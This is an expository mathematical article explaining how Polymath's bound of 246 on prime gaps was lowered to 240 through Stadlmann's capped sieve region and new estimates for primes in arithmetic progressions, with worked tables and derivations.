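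Maynard stated the criterion for the larger simplex t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1, where the ratio must exceed 4. The two versions are equivalent because any function F on the larger simplex gives a function F(4t_1, …, 4t_k) on the smaller one, with a quarter of the ratio kJ/I. The change of variables divides I by 4^k. It divides J by 4^(k+1), because the inner integral shrinks by a factor of 4, squaring turns this into 16, and the other k − 1 variables contribute 4^(k−1). M_k, from the history above, is the largest value that the ratio can approach on the larger simplex, so M_k > 4 means that some F on the smaller simplex has a ratio above 1.

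For a general level of distribution θ, the scaling factor is θ/2 instead of 1/4. Under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture it approaches 1/2, so M_k only has to exceed 2. Maynard showed that M_5 does.

### The constant function and better ones

The simplest choice is F = 1 on the whole simplex of size 1. Then I is the volume of the simplex, which is 1/k!. To find J, let s be the sum of the other k − 1 variables. The remaining variable runs from 0 to 1 − s, so the inner integral is 1 − s, and

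J = ∫ (from 0 to 1) (1 − s)² · s^(k−2)/(k − 2)! ds = 2/(k + 1)!.

The ratio kJ/I = 2k/(k + 1) is below 2 for every k, so after scaling, the expected number of primes is below 1/2, however long the tuple. Soundararajan gives the same figure, half a prime, for the classical Selberg weights. Apart from a constant factor, these use f = (1 − t_1 − … − t_k)^k, which becomes a constant when differentiated once in each variable.

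The next choice to try is F = (1 − t_1 − … − t_k)^ℓ, which puts less weight near the outer face of the simplex. A similar calculation gives the ratio

2(2ℓ + 1)k / ((ℓ + 1)(k + 2ℓ + 1)).

Multiplying this by θ/2 gives the 2005 formula of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım. With k = 50, the ratio rises from 1.96 at ℓ = 0 to 3.07 at ℓ = 3 and then falls.

In the table below, the first two columns of ratios come from these formulas and the last two from Polymath. All are for the simplex of size 1, so the ratio must exceed 4.

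| k | Constant F | Best power of 1 − t_1 − … − t_k | Best general F found | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.38593 | 1.38630 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1.875 | 2.00714 | 2.01180 |
| 10 | 1.818 | 2.308 | 2.54547 | 2.55843 |
| 50 | 1.961 | 3.070 | 3.93586 | 3.99187 |
| 53 | 1.963 | 3.092 | 3.98621 | 4.04665 |
| 54 | 1.964 | 3.098 | 4.00238 | 4.06425 |
| 100 | 1.980 | 3.303 | 4.46424 | 4.65169 |

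General functions help little with short tuples but a great deal with long ones. Mathematicians find good functions by combining symmetric polynomials and solving an eigenvalue problem for the best coefficients.

The upper limit in the last column is (k/(k − 1)) log k, and its proof is short. Let s now be the sum of all k variables, and for each i let

G_i = ((k − 1)/log k) · 1/(1 − s + k·t_i).

The integral of G_i over t_i is exactly 1, whatever the other variables are. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore gives

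( ∫ F dt_i )² ≤ ∫ F²/G_i dt_i.

Integrating this over the other variables and adding the k inequalities gives J_1 + … + J_k on the left. The right side is the integral of F² times the sum of the 1/G_i, which is log k/(k − 1) times the sum of the k terms 1 − s + k·t_i. Those terms add up to k − ks + ks = k at every point of the simplex. So the right side is (k/(k − 1)) log k times I, and the ratio (J_1 + … + J_k)/I is at most (k/(k − 1)) log k for every F.

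The proof also suggests how to choose a good F. The inequality for t_i is an equality only if F is proportional to G_i as t_i varies. Such a function falls to half its starting value over about the first 1/k of t_i's available range, then decreases slowly. A good F should therefore favour small divisors but still give substantial weight to much larger ones.

### The epsilon enlargement

Polymath got past the upper limit for k = 50 by making the simplex slightly larger.

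This is possible because the two counts have different limits. The count of integers works for moduli up to almost x, but a simplex of size 1/4 only produces moduli up to x^(1/2). The count of primes prevents a larger simplex, but in that count one of the divisors is always 1, so only the other k − 1 contribute to the modulus. Maynard had noticed that his estimate for the primes needs a bound only on the product of any k − 1 of the divisors. He did not pursue this because the numerical benefit was very small for k ≥ 3.

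Polymath let F be nonzero as long as t_1 + … + t_k ≤ (1 + ε)/4, for a small positive number ε. When n + h_i is prime, the sum inside the square splits into two parts. Let A contain the terms in which the other k − 1 log-sizes add up to less than (1 − ε)/4, and let B contain the rest. The weight is then

ν(n) = (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B² ≥ A² + 2AB.

In B², the moduli can have log-size up to (1 + ε)/2, which is too large for the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. In A² and AB, at least one of the two lists comes from A, so the modulus has log-size at most (1 − ε)/4 + (1 + ε)/4 = 1/2, which the theorem covers. We can drop B² because doing so can only lower the estimate of the weight on primes, and showing that N is positive requires only a lower bound for that weight.

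The product AB contributes almost nothing to the final integral, since A and B come from regions that hardly overlap. This leaves a restricted form of J on the simplex of size 1 + ε. The inner integral over t_i is the same as before, but the outer integral covers only points where the other k − 1 variables sum to at most 1 − ε.

Enlarging the simplex lets t_i go up to 1 + ε − s instead of 1 − s, where s is the sum of the other variables. However, the integral J now leaves out everything with s above 1 − ε, while the integral I still covers the whole enlarged simplex. The loss can be small because t_i has a range of at most 2ε in the omitted part. Whether there is a net gain depends on F. A constant F with k = 50 and ε = 1/25 gives a worse result than before, because most of the volume of a 50-dimensional simplex lies close to its outer face.

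A case with four variables is simple enough to check by hand. Without the enlargement, the upper limit for k = 4 is 1.848. Polymath took ε = 0.168 and

F = 1 − 0.784 · (t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4)

on the enlarged simplex. This gives I = 0.0072800 and J = 0.0036502, and the ratio 4J/I is 2.0056. Under the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, where the ratio must exceed 2, a linear function is therefore enough to find two primes in every admissible 4-tuple. The ordinary conjecture would not be enough for this argument. With levels near 1, the enlarged simplex produces moduli beyond x, so even the total weight is no longer easy to calculate.

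This difficulty does not arise with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, because the moduli only go up to x^((1+ε)/2). The results for tuples of about 50 members were as follows.

| k | ε | Ratio (must exceed 4) | Largest degree of polynomial | Bound on H_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0 | above 4.00238 | 23 | 270 |
| 51 | 1/50 | above 4.00156 | 22 | 252 |
| 50 | 0 | at most 3.99187 | any | none |
| 50 | 1/25 | above 4.0043 | 27 | 246 |

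Enlarging the simplex by a factor of 1 + ε without restricting J would increase the ratio by the same factor. For k = 50 and ε = 1/25, the best value found would rise from 3.936 to about 4.093. The restriction removes more than half of this gain, but the final ratio is still above 4, at 4.0043 (1.0011 in Stadlmann's scaling). The proof also needed polynomials of high degree, since those up to degree 25 gave only 4.00124.

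For k = 49, the upper limit on the ordinary simplex is 3.973. Enlarging the simplex raises this limit by at most a factor of 1 + ε, to 4.13 for ε = 1/25. The limit therefore does not rule out reaching k = 49 with the enlargement alone. Stadlmann kept the enlargement and added another region to the support, where the newer estimates for primes in arithmetic progressions apply.

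## What was the new idea that got past 246?

Stadlmann changed the region where the sieve function F may be non-zero. Polymath's region for 246 relies on the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem alone, which covers every modulus below x^(1/2) but no larger ones. Stadlmann's region extends slightly further, but only at points whose moduli have enough small prime factors for Zhang-type estimates to apply.

### Larger totals or larger coordinates

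The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows every point whose coordinates t_1, …, t_k sum to at most 1/4. Estimates for smooth moduli allow a larger sum, but they require every coordinate to be at most δ.

In Polymath's estimate, the two limits depend on each other. If the total may reach 1/4 + ϖ, then 600ϖ + 180δ must be less than 7. The table shows the effect for a few values of δ.

| Limit on each coordinate | Limit on the total | Non-zero coordinates needed to reach that total |
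|---|---|---|
| none (Bombieri–Vinogradov) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.035 | 0.2512 | 8 |
| 0.028 | 0.2533 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.2557 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.2587 | 26 |
| 0.005 | 0.2602 | 53 |

Even the last row raises the total by only 4 percent, and a tuple with 49 members cannot reach that total at all.

The limit on each coordinate weakens the sieve considerably because large coordinates contribute a lot to J, which measures the weight on primes, and little to I, which measures the total weight. Suppose that k = 49 and that 48 of the coordinates add up to 0.125, half of what the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows. Let the remaining coordinate t run from 0 to 0.125, with F proportional to 1/(0.125 + 48t), the shape suggested by the proof of the upper limit (k/(k − 1)) log k. Cutting t off at 0.028 removes 37 percent of the integral of F, and therefore 60 percent of the square of that integral, which enters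 J. The same cut removes only 7 percent of the integral of F², which enters I.

The loss is smaller when the other coordinates leave less room. If they add up to 0.2, the cut removes 27 percent of the square. But a gain of one or two percent in the total cannot make up for losses this large.

### Joining two regions

Stadlmann's introduction proposes a region S that is the union of two parts. We call a coordinate *large* if it exceeds δ.

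- S_BV contains the points with t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1/4.
- S_Z contains the points with 1/4 ≤ t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1/4 + ω whose large coordinates add up to at most b_m, where m is the number of large coordinates.

S_BV is the ordinary simplex from the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, and S_Z is a thin layer on top of it. Unlike Polymath's region for smooth moduli, S_Z can contain points with large coordinates, as long as their sum stays below the cap b_m.

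This cap ensures that moduli beyond x^(1/2) have a large smooth factor. A coordinate of at most δ represents a divisor of at most x^δ, which has no prime factor above x^δ, so only the large coordinates can contribute larger primes. If two points of S_Z, each with a cap of 0.17, produce a modulus of log-size at least 1/2, their large divisors contribute at most 0.34 to the log-size. Small divisors contribute the rest, so the modulus has a smooth factor of log-size at least 0.16.

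The cap is stricter than necessary for some divisors. At x = 10^100 and δ = 0.028, a divisor counts as large if it exceeds about 630. The number 2,310 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 therefore counts as large, although all its prime factors are tiny. Changing the region cannot exempt it, because F takes the same value for 2,310 as for a prime of about the same size.

### What the smooth factor is for

Zhang-type estimates need the modulus to have divisors of particular sizes. Suppose an estimate needs a divisor with log-size between a and b, where b − a is at least δ. Stadlmann builds such a divisor as follows.

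1. Choose which of the large divisors to include. Their log-sizes may add up to at most b, and those of the large divisors left out may add up to at most 1/2 − a.
2. Multiply the included divisors together.
3. Multiply the result by the small primes of the smooth factor, one at a time, until its log-size reaches a.

As with fully smooth moduli, each step is too short for the product's log-size to skip the interval from a to b. The small primes also don't run out before the product reaches the interval, because if the modulus has log-size at least 1/2 and the divisors left out account for at most 1/2 − a, the rest of the modulus accounts for at least a.

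For example, suppose the large divisors have a combined log-size of at most 0.34. Then we can find a divisor that includes all of them and has log-size in any given interval of length δ between 0.34 and 1/2. Dividing the modulus by such a divisor gives another divisor, so we can reach small targets too.

According to Charton and colleagues, who later used this method to prove the bound of 212, Stadlmann's advance was to change the shape of the region instead of simply enlarging it. They call the large divisors "rough factors" and describe the smooth factor as "small change". The caps limit both the number and the total size of the rough factors, so one can distribute them among the divisors that an estimate needs and then use the small primes to bring each divisor to the right size.

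### One point from each region

Squaring the sum in the sieve weight combines every point of S with every other point. Let A be the part of the sum from S_BV and B the part from S_Z. The square is then A² + 2AB + B².

The moduli in A² stay below x^(1/2), apart from an arbitrarily small margin, so the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers them. Each modulus in B² comes from two points that both satisfy the caps, so it has a large smooth factor whenever it exceeds x^(1/2). One could even drop B² from the weight on primes, as in the epsilon enlargement. The mixed term 2AB can be negative, so the proof has to estimate it. Its moduli can also exceed x^(1/2), and only one of the two points behind each modulus satisfies a cap.

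The point from S_BV may have a single coordinate of 1/4, which can stand for a prime of size x^(1/4). Suppose that the point from S_Z has one large coordinate of 0.15, which also stands for a prime, and small coordinates that add up to 0.103. The modulus has log-size 0.503. Its divisors have the following log-sizes:

| Primes included | Range of log-sizes |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 to 0.103 |
| the prime of log-size 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.253 |
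| the prime of log-size 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.353 |
| both | 0.40 to 0.503 |

The modulus has no divisor with log-size between 0.103 and 0.15, or between 0.353 and 0.40. With δ = 0.028, these gaps are too wide for it to be densely divisible, which requires a divisor within a factor of x^δ of every size. Polymath's estimates require a densely divisible modulus and Stadlmann's earlier one requires a smooth modulus, so neither applies directly. But the modulus still has divisors of many sizes. For instance, the prime of log-size 0.25 times a few small primes gives a divisor of log-size between 0.30 and 0.33. Stadlmann therefore had to prove versions of the estimates that require only the divisors used in their proofs.

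### The general region

Stadlmann wanted a region that contains as many points as the estimates can handle but is still simple enough to integrate over. She defined a family of regions, T_k(δ, A, B, ε), that divide the points into n layers according to their total and give each layer its own caps.

The numbers A_0, A_1, …, A_n mark the boundaries of the layers, with

−ε = A_0 < A_1 < … < A_n < 1/2 − ε.

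B is a table of caps. Its entry B_(j,m) is the cap in layer j for a point with m large coordinates. A point (t_1, …, t_k) with non-negative coordinates belongs to T_k(δ, A, B, ε) if, for some layer j,

A_(j−1) + ε ≤ t_1 + … + t_k < A_j + ε

and

Σ (over i with t_i > δ) t_i ≤ B_(j,m), where m is the number of coordinates with t_i > δ.

Whether a point belongs to the region thus depends only on the sum of its coordinates, how many of them are large, and the sum of the large ones. Reordering the coordinates changes none of these, so the region is symmetric.

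The parameter ε adapts Polymath's epsilon enlargement to the layers. Layer j has an inner limit of A_j − ε and an outer limit of A_j + ε. When counting the n for which n + h_i is prime, the proof keeps a pair of points from layers j and j' if at least one point's coordinates, leaving out t_i, add up to less than its layer's inner limit. The other point can have a total up to its layer's outer limit. Adding an inner and an outer limit cancels ε, so the moduli from layers j and j' go up to log-size A_j + A_(j').

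Two layers with A_1 = 1/4 and A_2 = 1/4 + ω, and with lower-layer caps too high to exclude anything, give the union of S_BV and S_Z, apart from the enlargement. Other choices avoid the difficult mixed pairs. If A_1 = 0.247 and A_2 = 0.253, a pair with one point from each layer gives moduli only up to x^0.5, which the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem can handle, so the lower layer needs no caps. But the inner limit for two points of the lower layer falls to 0.247 − ε, so J includes less of their weight on primes.

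The caps within a layer must also satisfy

δ < B_(j,m) ≤ B_(j,m+1) ≤ B_(j,m) + δ.

This condition is needed because the sieve weights use f, while the integrals use F. We recover f by integrating F over all larger values of each coordinate, so f can be non-zero at any point reached by lowering the coordinates of a point where F is non-zero. Lowering a coordinate must therefore never violate a cap.

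Without the condition, lowering a coordinate could make a point violate the cap. Suppose that δ = 0.028, that one large coordinate may be at most 0.05, and that two may add up to at most 0.17. A point with two coordinates of 0.085 satisfies the cap, but lowering one of them to 0.02 leaves a single large coordinate of 0.085, which is above 0.05. Under Stadlmann's condition, losing a large coordinate lowers the cap by at most δ, while the sum of the large coordinates falls by more than δ, so the remaining ones still satisfy their cap.

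### The region in the published proof

For the bound of 240, Stadlmann used what she calls a "quite simple" choice, with a single layer:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Members of the tuple, k | 49 |
| Threshold for a large coordinate, δ | 0.028 |
| Enlargement, ε | 0.0075 |
| Layer boundary, A_1 | 0.253 |
| Cap for one or two large coordinates | 0.15 |
| Cap for three or more large coordinates | 0.17 |

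The layer contains totals from 0 up to A_1 + ε = 0.2605. At x = 10^100, the divisors in a list therefore have a product below about 10^26. The divisors above 630 have a product of at most 10^15 if there are one or two of them, and at most 10^17 if there are more. No point in the region has more than six large coordinates, because seven would add up to more than 7 · 0.028 = 0.196, which is over the limit.

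Because there is only one layer, the caps apply to every point, including those with totals below 1/4. The published region therefore does not contain all of S_BV, and the mixed pairs from the introduction do not occur in it. No modulus has a prime factor above x^0.15, and every modulus of at least x^(1/2) has a smooth factor of log-size at least 0.16. The proof still combines both kinds of theorem, using the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem for moduli below x^(1/2) and the new estimates for the rest.

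Polymath's region for 246 has no caps and contains every point whose coordinates add up to at most 0.26.

| Large coordinates | Sum of the small coordinates | Total | Sum of the large ones and its cap | In Stadlmann's region? | In Polymath's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16, cap 0.15 | no | yes |
| two of 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.14, cap 0.15 | yes | yes |
| two of 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16, cap 0.15 | no | yes |
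| three of 0.055 | 0.09 | 0.255 | 0.165, cap 0.17 | yes | yes |
| seven of 0.029 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203, cap 0.17 | no | yes |
| none | 0.252 (nine of 0.028) | 0.252 | no cap applies | yes | yes |
| none | 0.2603 | 0.2603 | no cap applies | yes | no |

Because of the threshold at δ, a set of coordinates can be rejected even though its total is smaller than that of an accepted set. For example, nine coordinates of 0.028 are acceptable because they all count as small, but seven of 0.029 are not, because they all count as large and their total exceeds the cap.

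### How it differs from Polymath's region

Polymath stated their limits as 1 + ε and 1 − ε, with ε = 1/25, for a simplex of size 1. Dividing these limits by 4 converts them to Stadlmann's scale, where Polymath's region has A_1 = 0.25 and ε = 0.01. The other figures below follow from the parameters in the two papers.

| | Polymath | Stadlmann |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the tuple | 50 | 49 |
| Outer limit, for the total of all coordinates | 0.26 | 0.2605 |
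| Inner limit, for the other k − 1 coordinates when counting primes | 0.24 | 0.2455 |
| Limit on the moduli | x^0.5 | x^0.506 |
| Largest possible single coordinate | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Largest possible sum of coordinates above 0.028 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The outer limit hardly changes. Apart from a very thin layer at the top, every point in Stadlmann's region also satisfies Polymath's limit, and the caps exclude some points that Polymath's limit allows. The main gain is in the inner limit, which rises by 0.0055. The integral J can therefore count primes over more of the region, while the integral I covers almost the same totals as before.

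A rough calculation shows why this could be enough to remove one member from the tuple. Enlarging Stadlmann's region by a factor of 1/0.253 gives it the same form as Polymath's, with limits of 1 + 0.03 and 1 − 0.03. The ratio of integrals then has to exceed only 1/0.253, or about 3.953, instead of 4. Polymath reached a ratio of 4.0043 with 50 members. If going to 49 members lowers the ratio by about 0.02, as the growth of log k suggests, a region without caps would give about 3.984. This leaves a margin of about 0.03 for losses from the caps and any other differences, such as simpler polynomials or a different ε.

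Polymath's older approach could have lowered the requirement just as far. When every coordinate is below 0.028, their estimate for smooth moduli allows totals up to 0.2533, almost exactly Stadlmann's value of A_1. But her region allows a single coordinate to be more than five times as large. In the example with 48 coordinates adding up to 0.125, the older limit of 0.028 removes 60 percent of the square that enters J. If those 48 coordinates are all small, Stadlmann's caps remove nothing, because the outer limit on the total already keeps the remaining coordinate to at most 0.1355, below its cap of 0.15.

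## What had to be proved about primes in arithmetic progressions?

Stadlmann needed new estimates only for moduli between x^(1/2), the limit of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, and x^0.506. For x = 10^100, these moduli lie between 10^50 and about 4 · 10^50.

### The inequality

Let D be a set of moduli, and let f be a function of whole numbers, such as the function that is 1 at primes and 0 elsewhere. We call f evenly spread over D if, for every A > 0, there is a constant C such that for all x > 1

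Σ (over squarefree d in D) | Σ (n ≡ a mod d) f(n) − (1/φ(d)) · Σ (n sharing no factor with d) f(n) | ≤ C · x/(log x)^A.

Here n runs from x to 2x, and a is any integer with no prime factor up to x. The expression between the bars is the error for one modulus, which is the difference between the sum of f(n) over all n congruent to a and the fair share.

This inequality uses the same integer a for every modulus, whereas the definition of the level of distribution takes the worst remainder for each modulus. But C must not depend on a, and a may be as large as the product of all the primes up to x. By the Chinese remainder theorem, choosing a then means choosing a separate remainder for every prime up to x.

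The sieve needs slightly more than this, because one modulus can come with several remainders. For the tuple (0, 2, 6), a prime n and the modulus 35, there are four possible remainders (8, 19, 29 and 33), depending on which of n + 2 and n + 6 the primes 5 and 7 divide. Stadlmann follows Polymath in averaging the error over all the integers a that match one of the shifts at every prime. Each of the four remainders comes from a quarter of these integers, so the error for any one remainder is at most four times the average. With a 49-tuple, a modulus with j prime factors has 48^j combinations, but on average this multiplies the error by only a power of log x, which the inequality allows for.

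### Splitting the primes into products

It is hard to prove such an inequality for the primes directly. Number theorists first split them into *convolutions*. The convolution of two functions α and β is

(α ⋆ β)(n) = Σ α(b) · β(c), over all ways of writing n as a product b · c.

The simplest example involves the function Λ, which is log p at powers of a prime p and 0 elsewhere. It is the convolution of the Möbius function μ with the logarithm. For n = 12, the nonzero terms give log 12 − log 6 − log 4 + log 2 = log 1 = 0, as expected, since 12 is not a prime power. For n = 7, they give log 7 − log 1 = log 7.

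In this form the Möbius factor can be as long as n itself, so it is no easier to handle than the primes. Polymath used Roger Heath-Brown's identity to write Λ as a combination of convolutions with more factors. With up to 20 factors, no Möbius factor needs to be longer than about x^(1/10). The other factors are the constant function 1 or the logarithm, cut off smoothly so that each factor has a definite size. Stadlmann uses a different decomposition, Harman's sieve, but it leads to the same kinds of convolution.

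We call a factor *regular* if it is the constant function 1 or a logarithm, smoothly cut off, and *irregular* if the proof uses almost no information about its values. (The papers call regular factors "smooth", which is unrelated to smooth moduli.) A regular factor is useful because we can count its terms directly. If it is longer than the modulus, we know without further argument that its terms are evenly spread over all remainders.

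There are three main types of convolution in Stadlmann's proof:

- Type I has one regular factor, which must not be too short, and one irregular factor.
- Type II has two irregular factors of roughly similar size.
- Type III has three regular factors of roughly similar size and a shorter irregular one.

In Type II, the proof needs the irregular factors to have one property, called *Siegel–Walfisz*. It means that they are evenly spread in arithmetic progressions with very small moduli, up to any fixed power of log x. Classical theorems prove this for the Möbius function.

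The log-sizes of the factors add up to 1 and determine the type. One looks for a group of factors whose log-sizes total a value in a window slightly wider than 0.4 to 0.6, because the product of that group gives one factor and the product of the rest gives the other.

| Log-sizes of the factors | Group in the window | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | none, but 0.7 is longer than any modulus | I |
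| 0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | II |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 | none | III |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | II |

Polymath proved that there are no other cases. Suppose that no single factor lies above the window and no group lies in it. As factors are added to a group one at a time, the group's total log-size must jump across the window in a single step. Any factor that can make this jump has a log-size above 0.2, so any two of them total more than 0.4 and therefore at least 0.6. Four of them would total at least 1.2, which is impossible, and a similar argument shows that there are at least three. These three are long enough to be regular, so the convolution is of Type III.

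The last row of the table shows why the window has to reach 0.4. Five factors of log-size 0.2 can only form groups of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An estimate for two irregular factors that reached down only to 0.41 would not cover this case, and Polymath did not have a good enough separate estimate for products of five such factors.

The names vary between papers. Polymath call the case of two irregular factors Type II only if the factors are almost equal in size, and Type I otherwise. Stadlmann keeps these older names in her lemma titles, so a lemma titled "Type I" may concern two irregular factors.

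### Why the earlier theorems did not apply

Polymath's estimates require dense divisibility, which comes in several strengths. A number n is *y-densely divisible* if, for every R from 1 to n, it has a divisor between R/y and R. It is *doubly* densely divisible if one can choose this divisor r so that r is densely divisible, and can also choose it so that n/r is. Triple and quadruple dense divisibility continue the pattern. Every y-smooth number has all these properties.

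The simplest version of the new region allows moduli with a prime factor near x^(1/4), and such moduli may not be even singly densely divisible. By a criterion of Polymath's, the caps in the published region are enough for single dense divisibility with y = x^0.028, but not for double dense divisibility.

For example, suppose a modulus consists of two primes of log-size 0.145 and a smooth factor of log-size 0.213. It has divisors near every size, but double dense divisibility would also require a densely divisible divisor with log-size between 0.217 and 0.245. The smooth factor alone is too small, and any divisor containing both large primes is too large. A divisor with one large prime would have a smooth part of log-size at most 0.1, so its own divisors would have a gap between 0.1 and 0.145, which is wider than 0.028.

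Single dense divisibility is too weak for Polymath's theorems here. With moduli up to x^0.506 and y = x^0.028, their estimates for two irregular factors work only when the shorter factor is above x^0.416 for singly densely divisible moduli, x^0.404 for doubly and x^0.396 for quadruply. Only quadruple dense divisibility covers factors as short as x^0.4.

Stadlmann's earlier paper, published in *Advances in Mathematics* in 2025, requires even more. Its main theorem, which gives the level 0.525, is an estimate for two irregular factors and applies only to smooth moduli. The minorant she built from this theorem has level 0.5253, according to *Primes in arithmetic progressions to smooth moduli*. Neither level applies to a modulus with a prime factor of x^0.145.

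### The five new estimates

Stadlmann proved five estimates, Lemmas 3 to 7 of her paper, that require only specific divisors of the moduli. In the table, the moduli d go up to x^(1/2 + 2ω), and each required divisor must have a log-size in an interval of length δ. In Lemmas 3 to 6, γ is the log-size of one of the two factors, and in Lemma 7 it is the upper limit for the three regular factors. The table omits arbitrarily small margins.

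| Lemma and source | Convolution | Divisors that d must have | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, from Polymath's Type II estimate | two irregular factors, γ ≤ 1/2 | r, from γ − δ to γ | 24ω + 7δ + 2 < 5γ and 8ω + 3δ < γ |
| 4, from Polymath's second Type I estimate | two irregular factors, γ ≤ 1/2 | r as in Lemma 3; u dividing d/r, from 1/2 − γ − 2ω − δ to 1/2 − γ − 2ω | 24ω + 7δ + 1 < 3γ and 8ω + 3δ < γ |
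| 5, from Baker and Irving's Type I estimate | one irregular factor and one regular factor of log-size γ | r as in Lemma 3 if γ ≤ 1/2; r from 1 − γ − δ to 1 − γ if γ is between 1/2 and 1/2 + 2ω; none for larger γ | 12ω + 3δ + 1 < 3γ in the first case; 68ω + 14δ < 1 in the second |
| 6, from Stadlmann's 2025 estimate | two irregular factors, γ ≤ 1/2 | r as in Lemma 3; u dividing d/r, from 1 − γ − s − δ to 1 − γ − s; d_1 dividing r, from v − δ to v | 8ω + 4δ + 2γ < 1, 32ω + 10δ < γ and 48ω + 16δ + 1 < 4γ |
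| 7, from Polymath's Type III estimate | one irregular factor and three regular ones, each from 1 − 2γ to γ, with every pair totalling at least 1 − γ | r, from 1/3 + δ/3 − 4ω/3 to 1/3 + 4δ/3 − 4ω/3 | 28ω + 9γ + 8δ < 4 |

In the row for Lemma 6, s is the log-size of d, t is the log-size of r, and v = 2 + 2t − γ − 4s.

When the two factors in Lemma 3 have equal length (γ = 1/2) and the moduli go up to x^0.506 (ω = 0.003), the first condition becomes 0.072 + 7δ + 2 < 2.5, which allows δ up to about 0.061. The second condition is weaker and would allow δ up to about 0.159. The estimate therefore holds for every modulus that has a divisor between about x^0.439 and x^0.5, however the rest of it factorises. At x = 10^100, such a divisor has between 44 and 51 digits.

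The conditions become harder to meet for shorter factors. With ω = 0.003 and δ = 0.028, the value of δ in the published region, Lemma 3 works for γ above 0.454, Lemma 4 for γ above 0.423, and Lemma 6 for γ between 0.398 and 0.432. Together, these three lemmas cover two irregular factors from 0.398 to 0.5, a range that includes the critical value of 0.4 by only about 0.002. Lemma 5 works for regular factors above 0.373, and Lemma 7 for γ below 0.410.

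The level 0.525 comes from the conditions in Lemma 6. If δ is negligible and γ is 0.4, the second condition is 32ω < 0.4 and the third is 48ω < 0.6. Both reduce to ω < 1/80. Since the moduli go up to x^(1/2 + 2ω), this gives a level of 1/2 + 1/40 = 0.525. Polymath's level of 1/2 + 7/300 arises in the same way, because their strongest estimate for two irregular factors requires ω < 7/600 when γ is 0.4.

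### From a convolution to an exponential sum

The proofs of Lemmas 3 to 6 begin with the same steps, which come from Polymath's version of Zhang's argument. To illustrate these steps for Lemma 3, let m and n be the variables of the two irregular factors α and β, with log-sizes 0.54 and 0.46, and let the modulus have log-size 0.503.

1. Write the modulus as d = q · r, where r is slightly shorter than n. Here r has log-size 0.45 and q has log-size 0.053.

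2. Arrange the total error as Σ α(m) · E(m). For each m, E(m) collects the contributions of all q and n for which m · n leaves remainder a on division by q · r, minus the expected amount. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most Σ α(m)² times Σ |E(m)|². The unknown values α(m) now appear only in the first sum, which is easy to bound.

3. Multiply out |E(m)|². This produces two copies of the other variables, q_1 and n_1 in one and q_2 and n_2 in the other. Since m · n_1 and m · n_2 both leave remainder a on division by r, the difference n_1 − n_2 is a multiple of r. Because r is nearly as long as n, there are only about x^0.01 possible differences.

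4. The remaining conditions fix the remainder of m modulo q_1 · q_2 · r, which has log-size 0.556. This modulus is slightly longer than the range of m, so one cannot simply count the suitable values of m. Fourier analysis expresses the count as the expected amount plus a sum of about x^0.016 waves. The expected amounts cancel.

5. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, this time to remove the values of β. This doubles the variables q_1 and q_2 as well, so the waves that remain have a modulus of log-size up to 4 · 0.053 + 0.45 = 0.662.

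6. Show that these waves largely cancel when added over n.

Step 4 is *completion*, which replaces an incomplete sum over an interval with complete sums over all remainders. Step 1 is why the modulus needs a divisor r just below the length of n. If r were larger than that length, the only possible difference in step 3 would be zero, and such terms do not cancel. If r were much smaller, q would be larger, and the modulus in step 5 would grow.

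### The bound for exponential sums

The waves in the last step are complex numbers exp(2πi · c · n̄/q), which have absolute value 1. Here n̄ is the inverse of n modulo q, meaning that n · n̄ leaves remainder 1 when divided by q. As n varies, n̄ changes irregularly, so these complex numbers point in many directions and their sum should be small.

One can check this by hand for q = 7, where the inverses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 1, 4, 5, 2, 3 and 6. Adding exp(2πi · (n + n̄)/7) over these six values of n gives about 2.05, instead of the 6 expected without cancellation. André Weil proved that for a prime p, such a sum over all remainders is at most 2√p, which is about 5.29 here.

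Polymath give two bounds for sums over an interval of N values of n. The simpler one uses completion and Weil's theorem, and is roughly q^(1/2) regardless of N. The other uses the *q-van der Corput method* and is roughly N^(1/2) · q^(1/6), but it requires a factorisation q = r · s with r close to q^(1/3). Shifting n by a multiple of r does not change the part of each term that depends on r, so comparing shifted copies of the sum removes that part and leaves a sum with the smaller modulus s.

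For q = 10^12, and ignoring constants and other small factors, the bounds compare as follows.

| N | No cancellation | Completion | q-van der Corput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 |
| 10^7 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 320,000 |
| 10^9 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,200,000 |

Completion gives nothing useful when N is below q^(1/2), while the q-van der Corput method still works down to q^(1/3). For N above q^(2/3), completion gives the better bound.

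Stadlmann records the simpler bound as Lemma 9 and uses it in Lemmas 3, 4 and 5. In the example above, it gives x^0.331, the square root of the modulus x^0.662. The sum over n has x^0.46 terms, so the bound saves a factor of x^0.129. This is comfortably more than the proof needs to save, which is the square of the number of waves, x^0.032.

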